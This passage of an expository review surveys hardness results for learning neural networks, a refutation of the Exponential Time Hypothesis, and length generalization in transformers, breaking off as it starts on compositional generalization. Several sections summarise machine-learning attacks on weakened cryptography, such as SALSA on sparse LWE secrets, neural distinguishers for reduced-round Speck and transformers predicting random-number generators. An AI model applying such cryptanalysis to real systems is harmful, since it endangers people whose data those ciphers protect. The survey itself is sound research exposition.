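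Li and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks under these conditions, or even do slightly better than a constant guess. The result requires the network's width to grow slightly faster than √(d log d), and it assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm can estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor. Under a stronger lattice assumption, the result extends to noise far smaller than any power of 1/d, but they leave exponentially small noise open.

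Efficient algorithms for special one-hidden-layer networks commonly require linearly independent weight vectors, but here all the weight vectors are parallel to w.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Gaussian inputs spread out in every direction, but researchers often assume that natural data lie near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A set of photographs might vary in only a few dozen ways, even if each has thousands of pixels. This low-dimensional structure could conceivably make the hard targets learnable.

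Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, found that neural networks can be hard to learn even when the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional manifold. They constructed a one-dimensional curve that bends gently but passes through exponentially many corners of an n-dimensional cube. A random point on the curve looks much like a random string of bits, so targets based on parity remain hard. A statistical query (SQ) learner needs exponentially many queries to learn one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on this curve, and a version of the proof based on pseudorandom functions extends the hardness result to all polynomial-time learners.

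Learning on the curve is hard because the curve is so long. Learning is easy when, with a polynomial number of examples, almost every point on the manifold is close to an example. A network with a fixed number of layers and moderate weights gives similar outputs for nearby inputs, so the learner can copy the label of the nearest example. In experiments, networks learned from 1,000 examples when the inputs lay on a ten-dimensional sphere, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. On the winding curve, they succeeded only when that dimension was small.

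Kiani and colleagues suspect that real images lie between these extremes. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, they estimated dimensions ranging from 66 for images of "1" to 120 for images of "2". Covering a 66-dimensional surface at intervals of a tenth of its width would take on the order of 10⁶⁶ examples, so the guarantee for easily covered manifolds does not explain why networks classify these digits well.

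### Secrets in natural data

The theorems show that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, even small networks can encode functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Whether natural data contain such functions is a separate question that the theorems leave open. In every construction, a random secret, such as a private key or a hidden direction, determines the labels, and nothing similar seems to determine whether a photograph shows a cat. As with the SQ bounds, the hardness of a whole class is little evidence that the particular function a developer wants is hard to learn.

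Deliberately encrypted data are an exception, because the theorems support a definite forecast about them. Without the key, a network trained on ciphertexts from a secure system should do no better than chance at predicting the hidden messages, whatever its architecture or training method. A network that did better would have broken the cipher, so the forecast for any particular cipher is only as reliable as the assumption that the cipher is secure.

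## Neural networks against ciphers, and assumptions that have since fallen

Researchers have tested the forecast about encrypted data mainly on weakened systems to find out how weak a system must be before a network can learn it. Conditional hardness can also fail when someone disproves the assumption behind it, as happened in October 2026 to an assumption that supported many lower bounds.

### Transformers and Learning With Errors

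The longest series of experiments concerns Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem that underlies several new encryption standards. The secret s is a list of n whole numbers. Each example consists of a random list a, with entries from 0 to q − 1, and a label

b = a·s + a small error, modulo q.

"Modulo q" means that only the remainder after division by q is kept. If q = 17, s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (5, 12, 14), then a·s = 19, which leaves a remainder of 2, and an error of 1 makes the label 3. Without the modulus, linear regression would find the secret. With q = 2, the problem is to learn a parity when some labels are wrong.

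Wenger, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *SALSA*, first trained transformers on error-free labels. For n = 1, the models learned to multiply by the secret for q of up to 22 bits. They needed 10q to 50q examples, although only q different inputs exist. For n = 2, accuracy exceeded 90% at q = 967 but was only 30% at q = 1,471, and every model failed in higher dimensions. Secrets made up of 0s and 1s were easier to learn, but accuracy was high only up to n = 8.

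An attacker, however, can use a model that predicts only slightly better than chance, because it has already picked up information about the secret. Wenger and colleagues extracted this information to recover secrets in up to 128 dimensions, but these contained at most three 1s. Only 341,376 secrets of 128 bits have exactly three 1s, so exhaustive search would have found them too, as Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*.

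Later versions of SALSA first apply lattice reduction, a classical technique that combines examples so that most entries of a become small. Sums of small numbers rarely wrap around the modulus, which makes them easier to learn. Alfarano and colleagues compare the largest number of 1s in any recovered secret with earlier SALSA results and with Cool and Cruel, a method that uses the same reduced data but no neural network:

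| n | Size of q | Earlier SALSA | Cool and Cruel | Alfarano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 33 | – | 70 |
| 512 | 28 bits | – | 12 | 12 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 60 | 75 |

Lattice reduction removes much of the difficulty of finding a secret with 75 1s among 512 bits, which would take about 10⁹¹ attempts by exhaustive search. In the 256-dimensional setting with a 20-bit q, it shrinks all but 34 entries of a. The network then struggles mainly with the secret's 1s in those 34 positions. Earlier networks could handle three of them, and Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit to eight. A random secret with 70 1s has about nine in those positions, and the method recovers an estimated 38% of such secrets. Preparing the largest dataset for this setting took about 40 million hours of processor time.

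Without lattice reduction, the limit is lower. With n = 64 and noisy labels, a transformer recovered a secret with six 1s only after training on 50 million examples 20 times each. Counting repeats, it processed a billion examples to find one of about 75 million possible secrets. As with sparse parity, each additional relevant bit required much more training.

Larger models did not help, but repeating examples did. For one secret with 70 ones, ten times as much training on fresh examples cut the number of guesses needed to find the secret by a factor of about five. When the model saw each example 50 times, the same increase in training cut the number of guesses by a factor of about 90.

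The networks do compare well with some classical attacks when secrets are sparse. In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors*, Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) used the dimensions and modulus of Kyber, the basis of a US encryption standard, but chose secrets with only 9 to 11 nonzero entries. A real Kyber secret of this size has about 350 nonzero entries out of 512. SALSA and Cool and Cruel recovered the sparse secrets in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) report in *TAPAS* that AI attacks match or beat classical ones in "certain weakened LWE settings".

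### Shortened ciphers and weak generators

Many ciphers repeat a simple scrambling step, called a round, so researchers can weaken them gradually by leaving rounds out. In 2019 Aron Gohr did this with Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. He trained neural networks to tell from a pair of ciphertexts whether the original messages differed in a particular way or were unrelated. The networks were right about 93% of the time after five rounds, 79% after six, 62% after seven and 51% after eight, where guessing gives 50%. In each case they slightly outperformed a classical test based only on the difference between the two ciphertexts. Gohr also used the networks as part of a competitive attack on 11 rounds, half of the full cipher.

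Pseudorandom number generators made for simulations are much weaker than ciphers. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the last by the rule

next number = (a × current number + c) modulo m.

In 2025 Tao Tao, Darshil Doshi and colleagues trained transformers to continue such sequences. When m was fixed, the models could predict sequences with unfamiliar values of a and c for m up to 2³². When m was also unfamiliar, they succeeded for m up to 2¹⁶. Follow-up work that year covered permuted congruential generators, which also scramble their output, for m up to 2²². The number of earlier outputs a model needed grew roughly as √m, and for m of 2²⁰ or more, the model learned only if its training included smaller values of m. If the trend continued, a model would need about four billion outputs to predict a generator with a 64-bit state.

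None of these networks learned a full-strength cryptographic system, so the forecast has held up. But their failures are only weak evidence that a system is secure, because other algorithms can solve problems that are hard for a network. For example, simple algebra is enough to predict a linear congruential generator from a handful of its outputs.

### The refuted hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms existed, but they still took 2^(cn) steps for some constant c. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

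OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released another soon afterwards. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as, up to a polynomial factor,

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the ratio of the exponent to n is log log n / √log n. This is 0.75 for n = 2⁶⁴, 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶, and about 0.31 for n = 2¹⁰²⁴. It eventually drops below any fixed c, which refutes the hypothesis. This also refutes the strong version of ETH, which gives a more exact bound for formulas with longer conditions. Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an 18-page elementary proof.

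The refutation has no effect on 3-SAT problems that anyone could write down. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the stated running time remains an exhaustive search until a formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the formula's conditions). The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin (2026) found in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, even after his improvements, Anthropic's algorithm gains an advantage over the best earlier ones only at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, for formulas with as many variables as clauses.

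ETH was therefore a good guide to the time needed to solve any formula that could exist, but the mathematical statement, which theorems that assume ETH rely on, was false.

### A learning theorem without its premise

Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues published such a theorem in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* on July 15, 2026, about three months before the refutation. It concerns monotone formulas, which use "and" and "or" but never "not". Assuming ETH for randomized algorithms, they proved that learning monotone formulas of size n on n bits takes time n^Ω(log n). This holds even if the learner may answer with a far larger monotone circuit, of size n^((log n)^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero.

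The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a source of labelled examples. If the 3-SAT formula has a solution, a small monotone formula fits every example. If it has none, no monotone circuit of the allowed size does noticeably better than guessing. Running a learner on these examples can therefore reveal whether the 3-SAT formula has a solution.

The learning problem has size N of roughly 2^√n, so log N is about √n, and

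N^(log N) = 2^(√n × √n) = 2ⁿ.

A learner much faster than N^(log N) would therefore solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c. In July, that seemed impossible. OpenAI's algorithm now does exactly this, so the existence of such a learner would no longer contradict anything known. (The algorithm is deterministic, so it refutes the randomized version of ETH as well.)

The theorem remains valid because it is conditional on the hypothesis, but it no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT is not an algorithm for learning monotone formulas, though, so the conclusion may still be true. Fortnow makes the same point about all the consequences of ETH.

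A weaker assumption, that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.9) steps even for randomized algorithms, could restore much of the result. OpenAI's algorithm takes more steps than that, so it does not rule the assumption out. The same reduction would then show that learning takes about N^((log N)^0.8) steps, which still grows faster than any polynomial.

### Structured lattices

The hardness results for small neural networks with Gaussian inputs mostly assume that lattice problems are hard, and do not depend on ETH. In November 2026, Anthropic shared new results on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient. Its running time is n^O(log n) when the number of structured components is fixed, where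 n is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected it to grow much faster.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The theorems about cosine neurons and networks with one hidden layer assume that no efficient quantum algorithm works for every lattice, and a fast algorithm for some structured lattices does not contradict that assumption.

The result also has no practical effect so far. The current US standards use components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, and Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm helps only at far larger sizes. CIRG estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of two of these standards, but they expect the attack to improve.

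### Parity with wrong labels

Cryptographers also commonly assume that learning a parity from partly wrong labels is hard. Gaussian elimination fails here because adding equations also adds their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, each label has a correlation of 0.8 with the true parity, and a sum of t labels has a correlation of only 0.8ᵗ with the correct sum.

For n = 100, elimination typically adds together about 50 equations to isolate one unknown bit. The remaining correlation is about 0.000014, so a learner would need several billion such sums to determine the bit. If each sum combined only ten equations, the correlation would be 0.11 and about a hundred sums would be enough.

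The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman finds short sums by starting with an enormous number of equations. It divides the bits into blocks, groups equations that agree on one block, and adds equations within each group so that the block cancels. Repeating this for the other blocks isolates a single bit using about √n equations. In Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, the authors describe this algorithm and a variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky as still the best known after more than 20 years:

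| Examples available | Running time |
|---|---|
| 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) |
| n^(1+γ), for a small constant γ | 2^O(n/log log n) |

When few labels are wrong, other methods do better. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the running time of these methods as 2^O(ηn), where η is the fraction of wrong labels. They also point out that the assumption that noisy parity is hard has less theoretical support than LWE. An efficient LWE solver would also solve worst-case lattice problems, but the comparable results for noisy parity are much more limited. Much of the evidence for the assumption is that no one has found a fast algorithm.

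Kothari and colleagues used a similar grouping method for a different task, proving that no parity fits a set of random labels much better than chance. Their algorithm takes time 2^O(n/log n). They also proved a lower bound for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful general family of algorithms. Researchers usually take such a bound as a sign that the task needs time 2^Ω(n), but the new algorithm is faster. Like the statistical-query bounds, this one does not apply to algorithms outside its model.

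There was progress on noisy k-XOR too. In this version, each equation involves only k randomly chosen bits of the secret. (In a sparse parity, by contrast, it is the secret that involves only k bits.) Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, studied how many equations an algorithm needs to distinguish real labels from random ones in time n^O(k). If a fraction n^(−δ) of the labels is wrong, with δ between 0 and 1, the previous method needed more than about

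n^(δ + k(1−δ))

equations. Bangachev's improvement replaces k with k − 1. With n = 1,000, k = 5 and δ = 0.8, about 0.4% of labels are wrong, and the requirement falls from roughly 250,000 equations to 63,000, constants aside. With unlimited computing time, 2,000 equations would be enough.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable. One standard way of predicting hardness, based on low-degree polynomials, implies that the problem is hard at any noise level with fewer than about n^(k/2) equations, or 32 million in this example, but both methods succeed with far fewer. Bangachev attributes the wrong prediction to Gaussian elimination, which both methods use and low-degree polynomials cannot imitate.

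### The December 2026 statement

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

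The statement gives too little information to tell whether an assumption behind any learning theorem has failed. Kearns and Valiant's results depend on the security of RSA or the difficulty of factoring, and the statement mentions neither. It also gives no reason to doubt the lattice assumptions, because some of the unaffected standards rely on lattice problems.

An AI system breaking a cipher does not mean that a network can learn the cipher from examples. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers used a Claude model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. In work like this, a model studies a system's design and looks for an algorithm, much as a human cryptographer would. A SALSA transformer, by contrast, gets only inputs and labels, and training adjusts its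 weights to fit one secret.

Learnability impossibility results do not prevent a model from reasoning its way to a new algorithm, and such an algorithm can disprove the assumption behind a conditional result. Even then, gradient descent may still be unable to learn the function. For example, it cannot learn large random parities, although Gaussian elimination solves them.

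## Generalizing to longer inputs

Length generalization means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. With cryptographic targets, a network fails even on new inputs of the kind it trained on, but with some other targets it fails only when the inputs get longer.

Suppose a network trains on the parity of all the bits in strings of up to 20 bits, and then has to label strings of 100 bits. The network could learn to answer "odd" if the number of 1s is an odd number up to 19, and "even" otherwise. This rule agrees with parity on all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits. Random strings of 100 bits almost always contain more than twenty 1s, so the rule answers "even" nearly every time and is right about half the time. More short examples would not help, because parity and this rule label them identically.

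### What changes in a transformer as the input grows

A recurrent network can compute parity by flipping a stored value whenever it reads a 1. This procedure works at any length because the network uses the same weights at every step. A transformer processes all positions at once and has the same number of layers for 100 bits as for 20, so it cannot take one step per bit and has to compute parity some other way.

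Within each layer, positions exchange information through attention, a weighted average over the input. The weights add up to 1, so they tend to spread more thinly as the input grows. If attention weights all the bits equally, flipping one bit out of 20 changes the average by 0.05, and flipping one out of 100 changes it by 0.01. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, point out that because of this dilution, even a correctly learned procedure can need recalibration on longer inputs, so they gave their models a little extra training at each larger size. With this training, transformers maintained their performance on sorting and string matching as inputs grew, but not on finding shortest paths in graphs.

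Most transformers also use a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each token's place in the input. A network trained on 20 positions may never have used the encodings for positions 21 to 100.

### The prediction about parity

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with hard attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score, computes parity at every length. For any such transformer, one can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that the heads attend to them and the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length. In a long enough string, flipping one of the other unfixed bits changes the parity but not the output.

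Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over the input. Hahn showed that in these transformers, changing one symbol of an n-symbol input changes the final activation by at most a constant times 1/n. Flipping a single bit reverses the parity, so the network's predictions must approach chance as the input grows, provided its remaining operations cannot amplify small differences without limit.

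That condition matters because the same 1/n bound would make it hard to report the first bit of a string, which transformers learn well. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a soft-attention transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy. They used layer normalization, a standard component that rescales activations and can magnify tiny differences, to make its answers as confident as they liked.

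Their construction used a position encoding that depends on the total length, and later ones had other unrealistic features. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, avoided these features with a four-layer transformer that uses ordinary soft attention, a length-independent position encoding and no layer normalization, and proved that one layer is not enough.

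The one-layer proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. It is n for parity on n bits but grows only as √n for a majority vote, reaching about 8 for 101 bits. In a one-layer transformer, each component of a head's output is a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits, so the answer depends on a fixed number of such sums, combined through polynomial inequalities whose complexity does not grow with n. A theorem limits the average sensitivity of such functions to about √n, up to logarithmic factors, which is too low for parity.

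So a fixed-depth transformer with at least two layers can represent parity at every input length with a single set of weights. The remaining question is whether training finds such weights.

### Experiments on longer strings

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to compute the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of 3 to 40 bits. The models ranged from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. They all failed in much the same way outside the training range, so making the model about 260 times larger barely helped.

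In a second experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and no better than guessing outside it. Unfamiliar position encodings cannot explain this failure, because the positions were the same in training and testing. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models count the ones and apply thresholds to the count, much like the rule that stops at 19.

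Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) looked for a broader pattern in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* by training 20,910 models on 15 tasks, grouped by the kind of memory an ideal machine would need. They scored the models only on inputs longer than any in training and kept the best result from ten random starting points, which makes this a generous test of whether an architecture can learn the rule at all.

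Simple recurrent networks and transformers failed on tasks that need more than a fixed amount of memory. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that can learn to count, also managed tasks that need a counter. Only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on the harder tasks. For some architectures, more data did not improve generalization to longer inputs, even though they fitted the training examples perfectly. Grouping tasks by the memory they need was less useful for transformers, which have trouble with parity even though it needs just one bit of memory.

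### Why small errors matter more on long inputs

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offered an explanation for these failures, which were already familiar. It proves that a transformer can be highly sensitive to its input only if its weights are large or its layer normalization greatly magnifies small differences, either of which makes the network fragile.

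If a wide transformer computes parity perfectly, with outputs of +1 and −1, then moving its weights in a random direction, by however small a distance, produces a mean squared change in its output of at least about 1 on long enough inputs. Always outputting 0 would give the same error. In general, the lower bound is roughly the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length, so for majority it shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer.

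This explains how a network can seem to have learned parity without having done so. Training on 20-bit inputs tests the weights only at that length, where slightly wrong values still give the right answers. As the input grows, the same small errors lead to wrong answers. The proof also implies that highly sensitive transformers occupy a small volume of the space of possible weights, which fits the observation that transformers with random weights usually compute insensitive functions.

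Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length, and measured sharpness, which is how much a small random change in the weights hurts performance on average. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and two simpler functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. When a transformer learned parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

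The theorem describes the limit of very long inputs, so it does not give the length at which a particular model should fail. It concerns the shape of the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes, and its proof does not cover the masked attention used in most language models.

### RASP-L and C-RASP

Sensitivity does little to predict which low-sensitivity tasks transformers will generalize to longer inputs. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a broader test based on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to computations that transformer layers can perform. Their RASP-L conjecture is that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in a restricted version of the language.

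Xinting Huang and colleagues later made the conjecture precise using C-RASP, another version of RASP. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition and compare weighted sums of these counts with constants. Huang and colleagues proved that an idealized learner eventually generalizes to all lengths on every task with a C-RASP program.

Majority has a one-line program:

(number of 1s) − (number of 0s) > 0.

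The same line works for 20 bits or 20,000. Parity also depends on the number of 1s, but C-RASP has no operation that tests whether a count is even. For strings of up to 20 bits, a program can list the odd counts, as the rule that stops at 19 does, but no finite list covers every length. A more general result shows that no other C-RASP program can compute parity at every length either.

The conjecture therefore predicts that transformers will generalize to longer inputs on majority but not on parity, and experiments agree with both predictions. It also correctly predicts that transformers can copy longer strings than they trained on only if no symbol repeats. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the conjecture the most generally predictive account so far.

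Its positive predictions are less reliable in ordinary training. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks in which a model follows a long list of assignments to variables and reports their final values. The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent architecture:

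| Type of assignment | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | let x = 4 | Learned, but did not extend reliably | Extended fully |
| Overwriting | x = 4, later x = 2 | Learned, but did not extend reliably | Extended fully |
| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | Did not extend | Extended fully |
| Swapping | exchange x and y | Did not fully learn training lengths | Extended partly at best |

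Tasks with fixed values fall within C-RASP, so an idealized learner should generalize to longer inputs on them. Yet transformers without position encodings got worse as soon as inputs exceeded the training length, while those with rotary encodings, a common type, held up until about ten times that length. The theorem assumes ideal learning and long enough training examples, so these results don't contradict it, but they limit what a C-RASP program guarantees in practice.

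The results for recurrent networks went against a different impossibility theorem, in which Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network cannot compute parity if each update can shrink stored values but not reverse their sign. Networks of this type still succeeded on the self-reference tasks, which resemble parity. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction in which rounding makes parity possible.

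### How long the training examples must be

A proof that a model will eventually generalize is of limited use if nobody knows when. In 2021 Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues found that models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million or 3 billion parameters. But models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones.

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on how long training inputs must be for a transformer to generalize to longer ones. They asked when two transformers that agree on all inputs of up to N tokens must also roughly agree on longer inputs. Their proof replaces each long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both transformers. For a network that averages its input, a string of 100 bits with 60 ones can replace a string of 10,000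 bits with 6,000 ones. This doesn't work for parity, because strings of 10,000 bits with 6,000 and 6,001 ones have almost the same average but opposite parities.

For a one-layer transformer that computes with p bits of precision, N is at most on the order of the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷V⁶τ²/ε².

Here γ is the smallest gap between competing attention scores, V is the number of different tokens and ε is the permitted error. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position encoding and τ is the range over which relative position affects attention. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second quantity by 64. The bound is too loose for engineers to use when choosing a length, but experiments supported its qualitative predictions about which targets need longer examples.

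With more layers, there may be no computable bound. The guarantee from Xinting Huang and colleagues resembles Gold's identification in the limit, in that nobody can tell when the learner has settled on the right answer. Gold's stronger requirement, finite identification, requires the learner to detect when it has enough data. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that finite identification is impossible for C-RASP programs of depth two, and therefore for transformers with two or more layers.

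For any limit on program size, there are only finitely many programs, so some training length is enough to distinguish all those that behave differently. But no algorithm can compute that length for every size limit. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, Yang and colleagues construct a program that accepts a string only if the counts of its letters solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program accepts nothing. If the training length were computable, one could determine whether the equation has a solution by checking every string up to that length. But no algorithm can determine this for every such equation.

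This is a worst-case result, so particular tasks may need only short examples. If the transformer's precision is fixed throughout, a computable bound exists. It is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs require examples that long.

Henry and colleagues added the number of examples to the analysis. One of their tasks is to detect whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. The answer is always "no" for strings shorter than 15 letters, so a million of them are no more informative than ten. About three in a million random 15-letter strings contain the whole alphabet, compared with nearly half of random 45-letter strings.

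Their bounds follow the same pattern. Below a threshold training length, adding examples does not guarantee generalization to longer inputs. Just above the threshold, a modest increase in length can replace an exponentially larger number of examples, but the benefit levels off at much greater lengths. In experiments with ordinary gradient training, longer strings often gave better results for the same total number of training tokens. The bounds apply to fixed-precision transformers, which cannot compute even the majority function at every input length, and their constants are too large to give realistic numerical predictions.

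### Writing out the steps

Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer writes out the running parities, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded at any input length. In their experiments, sharpness remained low even on strings of about 300 bits.

A model that writes out its steps still has to find the right bit at each one. When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models on written steps, the models failed on longer strings much as they had without the steps. Even the early steps were wrong if the input was too long, which suggests the models had not learned a way to locate bits that worked on longer inputs. Large models did much better when the prompt contained a few worked examples.

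How far the steps extend also depends on the task's algebra. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer that tracks a changing state through a sequence of actions. In the favourable case, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. Parity is an example, with two states and the actions "keep" and "flip". After training on problems of constant length, the model provably solves problems of length up to d^c, where d is the longest length in the paper's setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

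Generalizing to longer inputs is harder when the task involves rearrangements of five objects. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move the first object to the third place, so knowing an object's old and new positions does not identify the rearrangement. Attention then spreads over distracting parts of the input, and the model generalizes only to a constant multiple of the training length. Training the model on its own written solutions can extend this range, doubling the solvable length in each round.

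Other experiments show how much length generalization depends on format. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a specially designed scratchpad helped models trained on 30-bit parities generalize to longer strings, but success at around 55 bits depended on the random seed. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), length generalization was much worse with more conventional position encodings than with a scheme that links each written step to the input it needs. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a language model to carry a state forward internally, which helped it generalize further on parity than a written chain of thought did.

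### Current language models

A short program removes most of the difficulty of adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and give only the sum. Accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

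Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 63% of GPT-5's: shifting one number relative to the other, and mishandling a carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. The carrying errors looked independent of one another. A 100-digit sum has about 19 columns that add up to 9 or 10, so a 1% error rate on each would leave about 83% of sums free of such errors.

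Newer models have trouble at much greater lengths. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reported that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on fixed values and overwriting, but fell to chance on self-reference and swapping when the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. *LEAPS* (2026) similarly found that in other models, recall stayed fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens while state tracking declined.

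The parity theorems do not fully explain these failures, because the theorems concern answers produced in a single pass and reasoning models can write out steps. A small error rate per step could be enough to cause the failures. A model that gets each update right 99.99% of the time would complete 10,000 updates without a mistake only 37% of the time. It might also lose its place in the input.

Transformers trained on short parities have failed to generalize to longer ones when they answer directly, as originally predicted, even though the claim that soft-attention transformers cannot represent parity was wrong. Writing out intermediate steps lets them handle longer inputs, but how much longer depends on the task and the format. A model can also avoid the problem by using code, provided that it writes a correct program and copies the program's input and output accurately.

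## Generalizing to new combinations

Compositional generalization means correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. The new inputs need not be longer than the old ones. Philosophers predicted that neural networks would struggle with this long before anyone had a good experiment to test it, and they were partly right.

### The systematicity argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human abilities come in clusters, a property they called systematicity. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist with a phrase book might know only one of the two sentences.

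Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. If a mind has separate symbols for John, the girl and loving, and rules for arranging them, then a mind that can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". In their view, the neural networks of the time gave each thought its own node with no internal structure. Such a network could be able to infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", because only their labels connect the two nodes.

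They accepted that a network could be systematic, since an engineer could include a node for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl". But they argued that nothing about networks guarantees this, so networks alone could not explain why all human minds are systematic. In their view, the only known mechanism that could explain it was a system of symbols and rules, and a network that merely implemented such a system would not be a rival explanation.

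For years researchers disagreed about what would meet the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that they had proposed quite a few networks, but that it was generally unclear whether any met it. Still, the argument seems testable, because if nothing guarantees systematicity, trained networks should have arbitrary gaps, succeeding on some combinations and failing on others just like them.

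### The SCAN test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this into a measurement. Their SCAN dataset has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a network has to translate each one into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

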